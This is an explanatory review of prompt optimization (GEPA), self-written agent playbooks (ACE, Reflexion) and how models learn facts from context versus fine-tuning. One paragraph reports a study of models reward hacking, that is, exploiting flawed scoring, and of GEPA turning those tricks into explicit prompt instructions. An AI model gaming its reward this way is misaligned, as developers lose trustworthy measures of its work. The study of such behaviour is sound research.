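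Later work, co-led by GEPA's first author, suggests that longer training can overtake prompt search. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, tested Qwen3 8B on CodeIO, where the model predicts the output of a piece of code. The fixed model scored 22.8% with its original prompt and 30.2% with a GEPA prompt, while reinforcement learning reached 41.4% after roughly 280,000 rollouts. On a harder version of HoVer, the scores were 2.6%, 10.1% and 19.7%, in the same order. These results don't overturn the original table, because the tasks were different and the algorithm was a newer relative of GRPO. But GEPA's advantage in that table seems to come partly from ending the comparison early, when prompt search has already made most of its gains and training has not.

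None of these comparisons shows what happens with the largest models. GPT-4.1 Mini's results include no reinforcement learning at all.

### Attempts to repeat the gains

In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) reran GEPA on the same six tasks and two models. The basic gain held up on Qwen3 8B, where GEPA raised the average score from 51.1 to 62.5. Merging again scored far below the starting prompt on IFBench, with 29.1 against 38.6.

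In Chen's rerun, Qwen3 8B scored 47.3 on AIME with the starting prompt and 59.3 with GEPA. In the original experiment, it scored 27.3 with the starting prompt and only 38.0 after GRPO. The most likely cause is a difference in settings, such as how long the model could reason. GRPO's one clear win was therefore over a baseline that other settings could apparently raise by 20 points, and Chen did not rerun GRPO.

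Chen mainly asked how much of GEPA's machinery is necessary. In the simpler control method, a model writes each prompt from a few random training examples, without reading any failed runs. A program scores the prompts on validation data, and the method keeps the best one. On GPT-4.1 Mini, this matched GEPA's average of about 61 with 55% fewer rollouts. GEPA scored 6 points higher on HotpotQA and also did better on LiveBench-Math, while the simpler method did better on IFBench and PUPA. Much of GEPA's benefit may therefore come from trying many prompts and keeping the best, and written feedback may help most when it identifies a specific missing step. However, these results come from a single run.

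On two newer reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, GEPA improved results on different tasks than in the original experiments. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) found no improvement on HotpotQA. For DeepSeek, GEPA's prompt scored 80.9 and the one-line starting prompt 81.5, and for Qwen, GEPA returned the starting prompt. But their version of HotpotQA supplied the relevant paragraphs along with distracting ones, so the models did not have to search, and better searching had been the largest source of the original gains.

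On the competition problems in MATH-500, GEPA raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%. DeepSeek's gain came largely from putting answers in the format the scoring program required. Qwen's gain seems to come more from better mathematics, since it solved 22 problems only with the new prompt and 3 only with the old one. The new prompt also lengthened Qwen's input from about 163 tokens to 1,414, and the model must process the extra tokens on every call.

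Giummarra and colleagues also estimated how often a search will pick a prompt that was merely lucky. If none of k candidates is really better than the starting prompt, the best one will still appear better on n validation examples by about

(σ_Δ / √n) · √(2 ln k)

where σ_Δ is the standard deviation of the differences on individual examples. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, n was 100, k was 9 and σ_Δ was 0.181, which gives 3.8 points. The winning prompt had gained 1.3 points in validation, well within this range, and it lost 0.8 on new questions. On MATH-500, the expected lucky gain was 3.4 points and the observed one 6.0, and that gain carried over. The formula treats candidates as independent, which they are not, so it is only a rough guide.

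Prompt search sometimes makes performance worse. *MAGE* (2026) reports one case where GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% on test questions, compared with 62.4% for the unoptimized starting prompt. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), which used command-line tasks, GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after one set of tasks and 195 after a second. Most of the added lines were lessons about particular tasks, and the prompt did worse on new ones. A prompt can overfit to its training examples much as weights can, but a developer can read the prompt and delete the lines responsible.

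### When a better prompt can help

The quality of the starting prompt accounts for some of this variation, so a large improvement may be due as much to a poor starting prompt as to the search. In *ESPO* (2026), the researchers deliberately began with bad prompts, such as one that told a model to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets. Adding worked examples to the bad instructions lowered the average slightly, to about 30%. GEPA raised it to 70.9%, and the researchers' own method, which also uses failures but writes shorter prompts, reached 74.7%.

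Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, offer a more general explanation. Suppose a search tests N prompts on one question, with M answers for each, and prompt n has a true success rate of pₙ. The measured success rates will differ from one another, with an expected variance of

((N − 1)/N²) Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) Σₙ (pₙ − p̄)²

where p̄ is the average of the true rates. The first term is noise, because the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. The second is the real difference between prompts. With two prompts that succeed 50% and 60% of the time and two answers for each, the noise term is 0.061 and the real difference 0.0025. The search would have little chance of telling which prompt was better.

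The real differences between prompts were large on IFBench but smaller than the noise on AIME. When Gao and colleagues ran GEPA on a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, it helped on IFBench but not on AIME. In Chen's results for the 8-billion-weight model, however, the gain was larger on AIME (12 points) than on IFBench (2 points). The formula explains why searches fail, but whether a benchmark suits prompt search evidently also depends on the model and the settings.

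More training questions do not necessarily improve prompt search. A prompt that helps on one mathematics problem may hurt on another, so different prompts' average scores become nearly equal over a large set. Gao and colleagues trained a prompt-writing model on only two AIME 2024 questions, chosen because scores on them varied most between prompts. The resulting prompt improved results on other reasoning tests and also helped a larger Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights.

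*Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) found that six ways of optimizing prompts tied on 190 very hard exam questions, and that structured prompt search did not significantly improve the accuracy of frontier reasoning models. It argues that a better prompt can correct how a model approaches a task but can't supply facts the model lacks, which require retrieval or a larger model.

### Coding agents and trained models as prompt writers

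GEPA reads three attempts at a time, so it can easily miss a pattern that shows up only across many. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, gave a coding agent a file of all the recorded attempts and asked it to write a better prompt. The agent wrote its own code to count failures, examined the suspicious cases and wrote rules. In one set of records, it found that 123 of the model's 284 tool calls were exact duplicates. One pass cost about $1.60 and needed no new rollouts.

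Singh and colleagues tested the prompts on GPT-5.4-mini with its reasoning turned off. The table shows the share of tasks the model completed when both methods could use only the same small pool of tasks.

| Benchmark | Starting prompt | Coding agent | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household chores in a text game | 56.7 | 83.3 | 74.0 |
| τ²-bench retail, customer service | 32.5 | 40.0 | 39.2 |
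| τ²-bench telecom, customer service | 19.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 |
| SpreadsheetBench, editing spreadsheets | 39.3 | 51.3 | 60.7 |

The average gain was 16.6 points for the coding agent and 10.9 for GEPA. But GEPA was limited to 120 scored attempts and had no separate validation set. When Singh and colleagues gave the search methods extra validation data, the coding agent stayed ahead on just two of the four benchmarks. Each test had only 40 or 50 tasks, so the small difference on retail is weak evidence.

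Another approach is to train one model to write prompts for a second model, which stays fixed. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) used GRPO to train a 9-billion-weight Qwen model to read ten attempts by gpt-oss-20b and write a prompt for it. The reward was gpt-oss-20b's accuracy with that prompt. On Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, gpt-oss-20b reached 51.6% accuracy with the trained model's prompts, compared with 44.8% with prompts by the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol. The trained model's prompts also beat GEPA's on Enigmata and on a set of hard reasoning problems. On PlanBench, a block-stacking benchmark, they reached 46.6%, behind GEPA at 50.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 58.1%.

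The trained writer also improved models from other families and models six times the size of gpt-oss-20b. A developer can therefore use reinforcement learning to improve a closed model without access to its weights. Training the writer still takes a lot of compute. It produced 12,800 prompts during training, and gpt-oss-20b answered ten questions with nearly every one.

Chen's results suggest that training the writer does not always help. With an older 7-billion-weight model, a trained writer and an untrained one did equally well on text classification. Training raised scores by about 2 points on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and on tasks that require free text.

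### Prompt search during training

Tiwari and colleagues combined prompt search with reinforcement learning by running GEPA again after every six training steps. Each search starts from the current weights and returns several good prompts, and they divide the next rollouts among these prompts. The group average in the advantage formula covers all the rollouts for a problem, so a rollout can have a positive advantage partly because its prompt was better.

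Alternating between GEPA and reinforcement learning scored 43.7% on CodeIO and 22.9% on the harder HoVer, compared with 41.4% and 19.7% for reinforcement learning alone. Running GEPA once and then training with the resulting prompt scored 41.5% and 19.3%, about the same as reinforcement learning alone. The prompt gave the model a head start, but the model eventually learned the same things in training without it. Running GEPA after training helped on HoVer, though less than alternating did.

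Alternating also produces weights and prompts that depend on each other. In a separate run of the HoVer test, the model scored 21.2% with its new weights and new prompt, but only 11.6% with the new weights and the original prompt. It scored 17.9% with a prompt GEPA had evolved for the untrained model. A company that trained its agent this way could not freely rewrite the prompt afterwards. On mathematics, almost all of the gain came from the weights.

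The searches added 18% to 48% to the rollouts in each step, but the combined method needed only about half as many rollouts in total to match the best score of reinforcement learning alone on CodeIO and HoVer. It also changed the model less. After reinforcement learning alone on mathematics, the model could hardly learn HoVer, but after training with the combined method, it learned HoVer about as well as the original model did.

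*P^2O* (2026) also uses GEPA to help with problems that the model usually fails. GRPO learns little from these problems because every attempt earns the same reward. The paper reports scores 21.5 points higher than GRPO's on AIME 2024 and 11.0 points higher on AIME 2025. Answers contained in the evolved prompts probably don't explain these gains, because the search used feedback on fewer than 300 of 1,980 hard training problems, and the AIME problems were not among them.

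Prompt search can also help people see what a model learned in training. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) studies tasks with flawed scoring, where a model can use tricks to earn a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. GEPA sometimes found fewer of these tricks than reinforcement learning did, perhaps because it makes a few large changes instead of many small ones. When the researchers gave GEPA answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, it wrote that model's tricks into the prompt as plain instructions.

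## Agents that rewrite their own instructions as they work

GEPA's search ends before deployment, but an agent can keep changing its context while it works, by writing down what went wrong and reading those notes on later tasks.

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had a model criticise each failed attempt in writing, then try the same task again with the criticism in its context. In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found the mug on a desk beside a lamp, but looked for a lamp elsewhere and failed. It then noted which desk the lamp was on, and on the second attempt it went straight there and succeeded.

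Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent solved 130 of 134 games. An agent that could retry but wrote no notes stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished about 22 points lower, so the benefit did not come only from the extra attempts. However, a note about where a lamp is in one house does not help in another. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the agent's notes did not help, and the researchers stopped after four rounds without improvement.

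Programming experiments showed how much the method depends on feedback. On 50 hard problems in the Rust language, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% when it wrote its own tests and reflected on the failures. When it reflected without running tests, it solved only 52%, because it could not detect when a program was already correct and made changes that broke it. Poor tests can also lower accuracy. On a set of Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1%.

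### Small edits to a growing list

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACE, a method for carrying lessons over from one task to the next. ACE stores the lessons as notes in a list called a playbook, and one model plays three roles in maintaining it. The Generator attempts a task with the current playbook in its context and marks which notes helped or misled it. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and any feedback, and works out what to learn. The Curator turns these lessons into a few new notes. An ordinary program then adds the new notes to the playbook, updates the counts of how often each note helped or harmed, and merges notes with nearly the same meaning.

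*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026), a later study of ACE, describes a note that the agent had marked as helpful 166 times and never as harmful. The note tells the agent to take identifiers, such as an artist's number in a music app, from the results of earlier commands and never to guess them. The agent sees the note but not these counts.

Suppose the refund shop's agent gets an error because it sent the refund tool an order number instead of an item number. The Reflector finds the mistake and the Curator adds a note about item numbers. The other notes stay as they were, including any about the 100-dollar limit.

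A model that rewrites all its notes at once might lose details from them, a problem Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. They observed it with Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which the model regenerates all its notes at each step. The test used AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write code to operate simulated apps. After 60 steps, the notes had 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model shortened the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached without notes.

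That is a single dramatic case, but ACE was also tested with full rewriting in place of small edits. On AppWorld's normal test set, the agent averaged 53.3 without notes, 56.9 with rewritten notes and 70.3 with small edits. About four-fifths of ACE's gain came from using small edits instead of full rewrites.

### Results with and without correct answers

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE mainly on DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model with 671 billion weights. In some runs, the model wrote its notes while working through training tasks before the test. In others, it wrote them during the test, attempting each task before learning from it. They also varied whether the Reflector could see the correct answers.

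AppWorld's score averages the share of tasks completed and the share of scenarios in which the agent completed every variant of a task. In FiNER, the model labels figures in financial reports with one of 139 types, and in Formula, it does financial calculations.

| Method | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| GEPA, with correct answers | 46.4 | 73.5 | 71.5 |
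| ACE before the test, with correct answers | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE before the test, without answers | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet during the test, without answers | 51.9 | 68.3 | 62.5 |
| ACE during the test, without answers | 56.1 | 67.3 | 78.5 |

ACE clearly beat GEPA on all three benchmarks. On AppWorld, it also beat filling the context with worked examples, which scored 46.0. The paper's headline score for an agent that writes notes during the test is 59.5, but that agent started with a playbook from the training tasks. Without one, it scored 56.1.

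Access to the correct answers made little difference on AppWorld, where faulty code usually produces an error message that the Reflector can learn from. A wrong label on FiNER produces no error, so without the answers the Reflector has to guess whether the label was right. Under this condition, nearly all of the gain on FiNER disappeared, and notes written during the test made the model perform worse than it did with no notes. Performance on Formula improved a great deal even without the answers, perhaps because the model could check some of its own calculations.

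The size of the gain also depends on the model. Notes written from correct answers before the test raised the average on AppWorld's normal test set by 17.0 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 6.0 points for GPT-5.1. Notes written during the test raised GPT-5.1's average by 11.6 points.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how harmful advice affects ACE's accuracy on FiNER by telling the Reflector to give it deliberately. Accuracy was still 76.1% with harmful advice at every fifth step, but fell to 66.7% with harmful advice at every step, four points below the model without notes. A few bad notes among many good ones apparently do little damage, at least when the good ones come from correct answers.

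### The cost of writing and reading notes

ACE took 9,517 seconds to adapt on AppWorld's training tasks, while GEPA took 53,898. ACE read 39 million tokens and GEPA read 204 million, mostly because GEPA tests each candidate prompt on validation tasks and ACE does not. The paper also reports that ACE used 75% fewer rollouts than GEPA, but its appendix reports that ACE used 43% more. The appendix seems to count each of ACE's model calls as a rollout but only whole attempts for GEPA, so the token counts are a better comparison.

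The token counts cover only one pass through the training tasks, but ACE's best playbook took two, according to *Retrieval over ACE Playbooks* (Bethina, Hong and Zhang, 2026). The saving in tokens was therefore probably closer to 60% than to the reported 81%.

ACE costs more than GEPA once the agent is in use. The agent read about 366,000 tokens per AppWorld task with ACE's playbook and 169,000 with GEPA's prompt. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, which reduced ACE's input cost by 83% in a test on GPT-5.1. But the same discount would apply to much of GEPA's input, so it doesn't remove the difference.

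### Deleting notes and choosing which to read

Like a system prompt, a playbook is easy to correct, because a person can find a wrong note and edit or delete it. Zhang and colleagues suggest the same approach for outdated advice and for personal data that a company must erase by law, although they did not test it.

Deciding which notes to keep is harder. The counts of helpful and harmful uses come from the model's own assessments, and a note may appear in many successful attempts without contributing to any of them. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* proposes using randomised experiments to choose notes instead.

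In practice, playbooks often keep growing. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026), which tries to train an agent's lessons into its weights, notes that ACE's released code adds entries without pruning them effectively. The paper limited ACE to 100 entries in its comparison to keep the context manageable.

In *DeepEdu-F* (2026), an ACE agent ran on FiNER for 1,000 steps and could only add notes to its playbook, with no limit on length. Accuracy peaked at 56.95% after 150 steps, then fell to 6.85% as the playbook grew to 919 entries and about 147,000 tokens. By the end, at least 90.6% of responses had no usable answer or the wrong number of labels. The long playbook apparently made the model lose track of the instructions for answering, which is a different problem from learning false facts about finance.

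Limiting the playbook's length would probably have helped. When Zhang and colleagues capped it at 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 tokens on FiNER, accuracy stayed between 78.3% and 78.6%. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) also lets an agent revise its method of keeping notes. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, and training took 4.8 times fewer rollouts than ACE.

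Another option is to keep every note but show the agent only the relevant ones. Bethina and colleagues tried this on FiNER, where accuracy was 74.3% without notes and 80.1% with the full set, which took up about 174,000 tokens. Selecting the 20 passages closest in meaning to each question gave 78.0% with about 2,500 tokens.

On AppWorld, Bethina and colleagues had a model pick the 50 most relevant notes for each task from the two-pass playbook. The share of tasks completed fell by 7.7 percentage points overall, and from 52.4% to 33.3% on the hardest tasks. The model chose notes based only on the task's instruction, so it could not account for unusual problems the agent would run into later. The same method helped slightly with a noisier playbook from a single pass, presumably because it removed more bad notes than useful ones.

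### Agents that meet each task only once

Reflexion's agent could restart a game after a mistake, but the refund shop's agent cannot take back money it has paid out, so its notes are useful only if they help with the next customer. The same limit applied to ACE's runs during the test, since each task counted only once. But AppWorld's tasks come in groups of close variants that use the same apps, so a lesson from one task often applies directly to another.

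In a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu (2026) tested whether the part of ACE that writes the notes could also improve with experience. Hu gave that part its own memory, which lasted across tasks, and in one version built up the memory beforehand by letting the agent retry tasks. On AppWorld, neither version was reliably better than ordinary ACE. With a smaller model, the added memory led to a much longer playbook and worse results.

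Hu then ran ACE on Toolathlon, a harder and more varied benchmark. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) describes it as 108 tasks across 32 applications, from Gmail to the server software Kubernetes, with 604 tools. ACE did not consistently outperform agents that kept no notes. The obvious explanation is that the tasks have too little in common, but the experiment did not test this.

Misleading failures may be another reason. Hu built an automated procedure to examine 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents failed unusually often, using the recorded attempts and the benchmark's internal files. It found problems with the benchmark in all 74 tasks, but good evidence of a mistake by the agent in only 35. These tasks are not representative, so the result does not mean that most of Toolathlon is defective, and a problem in the benchmark does not always cause the failure. Still, a Reflector given only a failing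 score will try to identify a mistake by the agent, and in many of these cases it would have to invent one.

Other benchmarks have problems like Toolathlon's. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, examined 34 tools in four other agent benchmarks and confirmed defects in seven of the tools. In a clinical benchmark, a tool reports that it has changed a patient's record when it has changed nothing. An agent that learned from this feedback could conclude that it never needs to check whether a change was saved.

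The shop could have the same trouble if its order system showed an old price for a coat. The agent would refund the wrong amount, and the Reflector might add a note to send every coat refund to the manager. The note sounds sensible and would prevent the same complaint, so it could stay in the playbook long after somebody has fixed the price.

### Training a model to write better lessons

Hu's variants gave the note-writer more text to work from. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, instead changed the note-writer's weights. They used two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights. One copy, the actor, attempted the tasks with its weights fixed. The other, the reflector, read the actor's system prompt and its last three or five attempts, then wrote a new system prompt for tasks the actor had not yet seen.

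The researchers trained the reflector with GRPO, the group-based reinforcement learning method in the GEPA comparison. For each set of attempts, the reflector wrote eight candidate prompts. The reward for a prompt c′ was

R(c′) = (1/k) Σⱼ r(eⱼ, c′)

where e₁ to e_k are the tasks the reflector has just read about, and r is the actor's reward when it tries task eⱼ again with the new prompt. Training therefore does need repeated tasks, even though the reflector is meant for situations without them.

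This method combines tuning and prompting. Training changes the reflector's weights but never the actor's. When the actor later meets a new kind of task, the reflector's weights stay fixed too, and only the prompt changes. Shalev and colleagues tuned the reflector to adapt the actor's prompt, but each adaptation was still text that a person could read or delete.

One pair of reflectors was trained on four types of household chore in ALFWorld and tested on two others. One test type required the actor to cool an object, which no training task had involved. After reading three failed attempts, the reflector wrote a prompt that told the actor to try places such as the fridge first. With three attempts per round, the actor's success rate on these tasks was 13.3% with the original prompt, 42.4% with prompts from an untrained reflector and 49.2% with prompts from the trained one. On the other test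 type, which involved two objects, the corresponding rates were 27.7%, 34.6% and 42.5%.

Most of the improvement on the cooling tasks thus came without training the reflector. The further gain of 6.8 points with training could be chance, because results varied by about 10 points between runs and each reflector had only ten runs. The gain on the two-object tasks is more convincing. Shalev and colleagues also trained reflectors on MiniHack, a set of small grid-based games. These reflectors did better than untrained ones in seven of eight comparisons on new types of game.

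The skill sometimes carried over to a very different setting. A reflector trained on MiniHack with five attempts per round beat the untrained model on four of ALFWorld's six task types. On tasks that required heating an object, the actor succeeded 40.6% of the time with the trained reflector's prompts and 21.9% with the untrained model's. But a reflector trained on MiniHack with three attempts per round did worse than the untrained model on all six types. The researchers suspect that the smaller batches contained too few successes to learn from.

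Each reflector took about 20 hours to train on four data-centre chips, which is worthwhile only if it can serve many later tasks. The reported success rates are also higher than a working agent should expect, because in each run the reflector wrote ten prompts in succession and the researchers reported the one that scored best on a fixed set of test tasks. The untrained reflector's results were also the best of ten, so comparing the two reflectors is fair, but the original prompt was scored only once. An agent that meets each task once would have no such test set and would need another way to decide when to stop changing its prompt.

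## Learning new facts and rules from context or from training

Suppose the refund shop puts the sentence "Item 4471 is the grey wool coat" in its agent's context or in its training data. Either way, the agent will probably be able to say what item 4471 is. But if it learned the fact only through training, it may not be able to give the grey wool coat's item number.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities. The name always came before the description for 30 celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and always after it for 30 others. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

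After training on descriptions followed by names, the model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but correctly described the same people from their names only 0.1% of the time. After training on names followed by descriptions, it scored 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse, where it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

The training loss helps explain why. Let n be Daphne Barrington's name and d her description. The loss on her sentence is roughly

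−log p(n) − log p(d | n)

Training therefore makes the description more probable after the name. A question about who directed the film depends on p(n | d), which is not in the loss. The two probabilities are related by Bayes' rule. Suppose 30 names are equally likely, and the model gives this description a probability of 0.9 after Barrington's name and 0.001 after each of the others. Then

p(n | d) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 29 × 0.001) ≈ 0.97

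The model's probabilities in the trained direction imply that the answer is almost certainly Barrington, but the network does not do this calculation. It predicts each token from the text before it, and in training it never had to predict her name from her description. If the sentence is in the context, the model can find the description there and copy the name next to it. Berglund and colleagues found that models handled reversals of this kind easily.

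Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this explanation by changing the training examples. Before each full sentence, they added a copy with some words hidden, so that a small Gemma model sometimes had to predict the name after reading the description. The model then got 45% of the celebrity reversals right, compared with near zero after ordinary training. When they never hid the name, accuracy was 0%. Measurements of the network's internal states suggested that even the successful model stored the two directions as separate facts.

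Word order can matter for rules too. Berglund and colleagues tuned Llama models on instructions to give a particular answer to a particular question. The models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time when the question came first, but less than 7% of the time when the answer came first. The shop's rule, "Ask a manager for approval before issuing any refund above 100 dollars", also puts the action before the condition. That order should not matter in a system prompt, but it might if the shop trained a model on the sentence.

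### The same invented facts in context and in training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared the two methods more systematically in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its context or through tuning, then tested whether the model could draw conclusions that followed from it.

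Most of their datasets used nonsense words, because a model might already have learned any real fact in pretraining. Their largest dataset kept the structure of real knowledge about 110 kinds of animals and objects but replaced the vocabulary, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals became "abmes". On the simpler datasets, the untuned model scored near chance without the information, which confirms that it needed the information to answer correctly.

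They tested three kinds of inference:

- **Reversals.** The model learns that femp are more dangerous than glon, and must prefer the statement that glon are less dangerous than femp to the statement that they are more dangerous.
- **Syllogisms.** The model learns that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and must conclude that all troff are yomp.
- **Held-out categories.** The model learns only one fact about a category, namely which larger category it belongs to. If it learns only that gruds are abmes, it must work out everything else about gruds from what it knows about abmes.

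Lampinen and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the right answer and the wrong ones, without showing it the choices. In the largest dataset, the wrong answers used properties that belonged to other categories, so a model could not succeed just by recognising familiar words.

On the celebrity dataset, the model scored nearly perfectly when the facts were in its context, but near zero after tuning. Guessing among the four possible names would have scored 25%. The tuned model did worse because its training data also included other celebrities in both orders, and it always chose the names it had learned to produce. The near-zero score therefore somewhat exaggerates the failure, although GPT-3 had also failed when it could answer freely.

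Context had a smaller advantage over tuning on the nonsense reversals. Nonsense words may make a long context harder to use, since accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. On syllogisms, context did much better than tuning, but the tuned model still scored above chance. It could have solved some of them by association, since a model trained on text that often pairs X with Y and Y with Z may link X to Z without logic.

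On the largest dataset, which had 2,200 short articles, learning from context worked only moderately better than tuning. The tuned model even got some reversals right, perhaps because it could infer the answer from other facts. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which suggests that they are birds. Held-out categories remained hard with both methods.

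Lampinen and colleagues put only a random eighth of the 2,200 articles in the model's context, because long contexts caused interference and made the model less accurate. The articles repeated many facts, so this probably removed less than seven-eighths of the information. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller Gemini model did worse with the articles in its context than after tuning, so the advantage of context also depends on how well a model handles long text.

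### Adding the inferences to the training data

If a model can draw a conclusion in context, a developer can have it write the conclusion down and then train on that text. Lampinen and colleagues did this in two ways. In the local version, a model rephrased and reversed each sentence separately. For example, given "femp are more dangerous than glon", it could write that glon are less dangerous than femp. In the global version, the model read the whole training set and one chosen article, then wrote what followed from the article combined with the rest.

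Tuning on the enlarged dataset did about as well as in-context learning on the celebrity reversals and better in many of the other tests. It even improved answers to reworded questions about facts stated in the original training text. The held-out categories remained difficult.

Splitting the enlarged articles into separate sentences for training also helped. If a fact and its rephrasing are in the same training example, the model can predict the rephrasing from the fact, so the loss is already low and the weights hardly change. When they are in separate examples, the model has to learn both.

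The global version takes a lot of extra computation. If the 2,200 articles average 200 tokens each, the full set has 440,000 tokens, and reading it once for every article means processing about 970 million tokens. Answering 2,200 questions with the full set in the context would require the same amount of reading. Reusing stored computation would reduce the work in both cases, but the global version also requires training on the added text. The method therefore makes most sense for facts that rarely change and that many customers ask about.

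The researchers also helped the local method by including worked examples of reversals in its prompt, which showed the model that wrote the extra data what kind of inference to produce. A developer seldom knows in advance which questions customers will ask, and so may be unable to provide such examples.

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two separate sets of invented facts but added inferences to the training data for only one set. On the other set, the model did no better than one with ordinary tuning. The added inferences had taught it particular conclusions, but not how to draw similar conclusions from other facts.

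They then used reinforcement learning to train a model to recall relevant facts in writing before answering. This helped on both sets, and on some tests, such as syllogisms, the model did about as well as with all the facts in its context. Pure reversals were still hard. When asked which celebrity had swum with the mythical Kraken, the model listed names and recalled what each person was known for, looking for a match. Each check uses the fact in the direction the model learned it. But this works only if the model lists the right name, and it often made mistakes when checking, so its accuracy stayed well below what it achieved with the facts in context.

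Another option is to keep the original documents and search them when a question arrives. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that this avoids having to guess future questions during training. It improved results on many of their tests, but their idealised search reliably supplied relevant material. In the shop, a real search for "grey wool coat" would probably find the line about item 4471, but a search for something vaguer could easily miss it.

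### Learning a pattern from many examples

Tuning does better when the model has to learn a pattern from many examples rather than draw a conclusion from a few facts. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* using formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In one language, a certain building block can be "3 1" or "1 2 3", and further rules combine such blocks into longer strings of digits.

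They gave 18 open base models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, the same example strings either through tuning or in the context, without instructions. They compared the loss on new valid strings with the loss on invalid strings one edit away from valid ones. The score, AUC, is the probability that a random valid string has a lower loss than a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

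With enough examples, such as 512, every tuned model scored above 0.99. Scores varied much more when models learned from examples in context. With at most 32 examples in context, the Qwen models averaged 0.78 and the Llama 3 models 0.59. Given the same number of examples, most models scored higher with tuning, though Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B did nearly as well from context.

The advantage disappeared when the researchers tested the models on five related languages with one to five altered rules, such as "1 3 2" in place of "1 2 3". Tuning and learning from context did about equally well, and both worked well only on the language with one altered rule.

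This is compatible with Lampinen and colleagues' results because the two studies test different kinds of generalisation. In Lampinen and colleagues' datasets, the answer to a reversal follows from the facts provided. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, nothing in the original digit strings implies that a rule will change, so the model cannot work out the new one with either method. In both studies, unfamiliar words made context less effective. Ghosh and colleagues found that learning from context was worst when the language used tokens that the model had barely seen in pretraining, while tuning was affected much less.

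Ghosh and colleagues' results on ordinary language conflict with their results on digit strings. When models judged whether one sentence follows from another, tuning did better even on text from unfamiliar genres. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that some models had seen this public dataset before, and note that the difference between familiar and unfamiliar genres is vague. Still, a shop's new requests are probably more like a new genre than a new grammar. The experiments did not test LoRA, instruction-tuned models or models with more than 13 billion weights.

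Adding more examples to the context eventually stopped helping. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B accept up to 128,000 tokens, but their loss on new strings levelled off before the context was full and then rose near the limit. A developer with thousands of examples may therefore gain little from a larger context window.

### Training on a stated procedure

Lampinen and colleagues also compared the two methods on learning a procedure, which a model must apply to new inputs. They invented a mathematical operation that turns one expression into another, roughly as a derivative does. With only a few examples, the model did better when it saw them in context than when it was tuned on them. As the number of examples grew, tuning improved steadily, while results from context hardly changed.

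In *Programming by Backprop* (2025), Cook, Sapora and colleagues asked whether a model could instead learn a procedure from its description alone. They used short Python functions with invented names. One, Blaankle, doubles a number and removes any minus sign, so −3 gives 6.

Their most successful method has two stages. The model first trains on 100 functions, with the code and 30 worked examples for each. It then trains on other functions with only their code. At test time, it sees only a function's name and an input, and has to produce the output. Qwen3-14B got 37% of the outputs right. With either stage alone, it got few or none right.

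The paper's subtitle calls an instruction "worth 100 examples". On these functions, training on the code of a new function did about as well as training on up to 100 worked examples of it. But both versions of the model had first gone through the initial stage, which used 3,000 worked examples. If every new function saves 100 examples, it takes about 30 new functions to save as many as the initial stage used. After training on the code, the model was still less reliable than when it had the code in its context.

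Code worked better than a description in ordinary English, although the gap was smaller for larger models. The shop might therefore do better to write its refund rule as a line of code in the training data. If it trained on several such rules, it should vary the wording that introduces them, because Cook and colleagues found that the method depended on this variation across functions.

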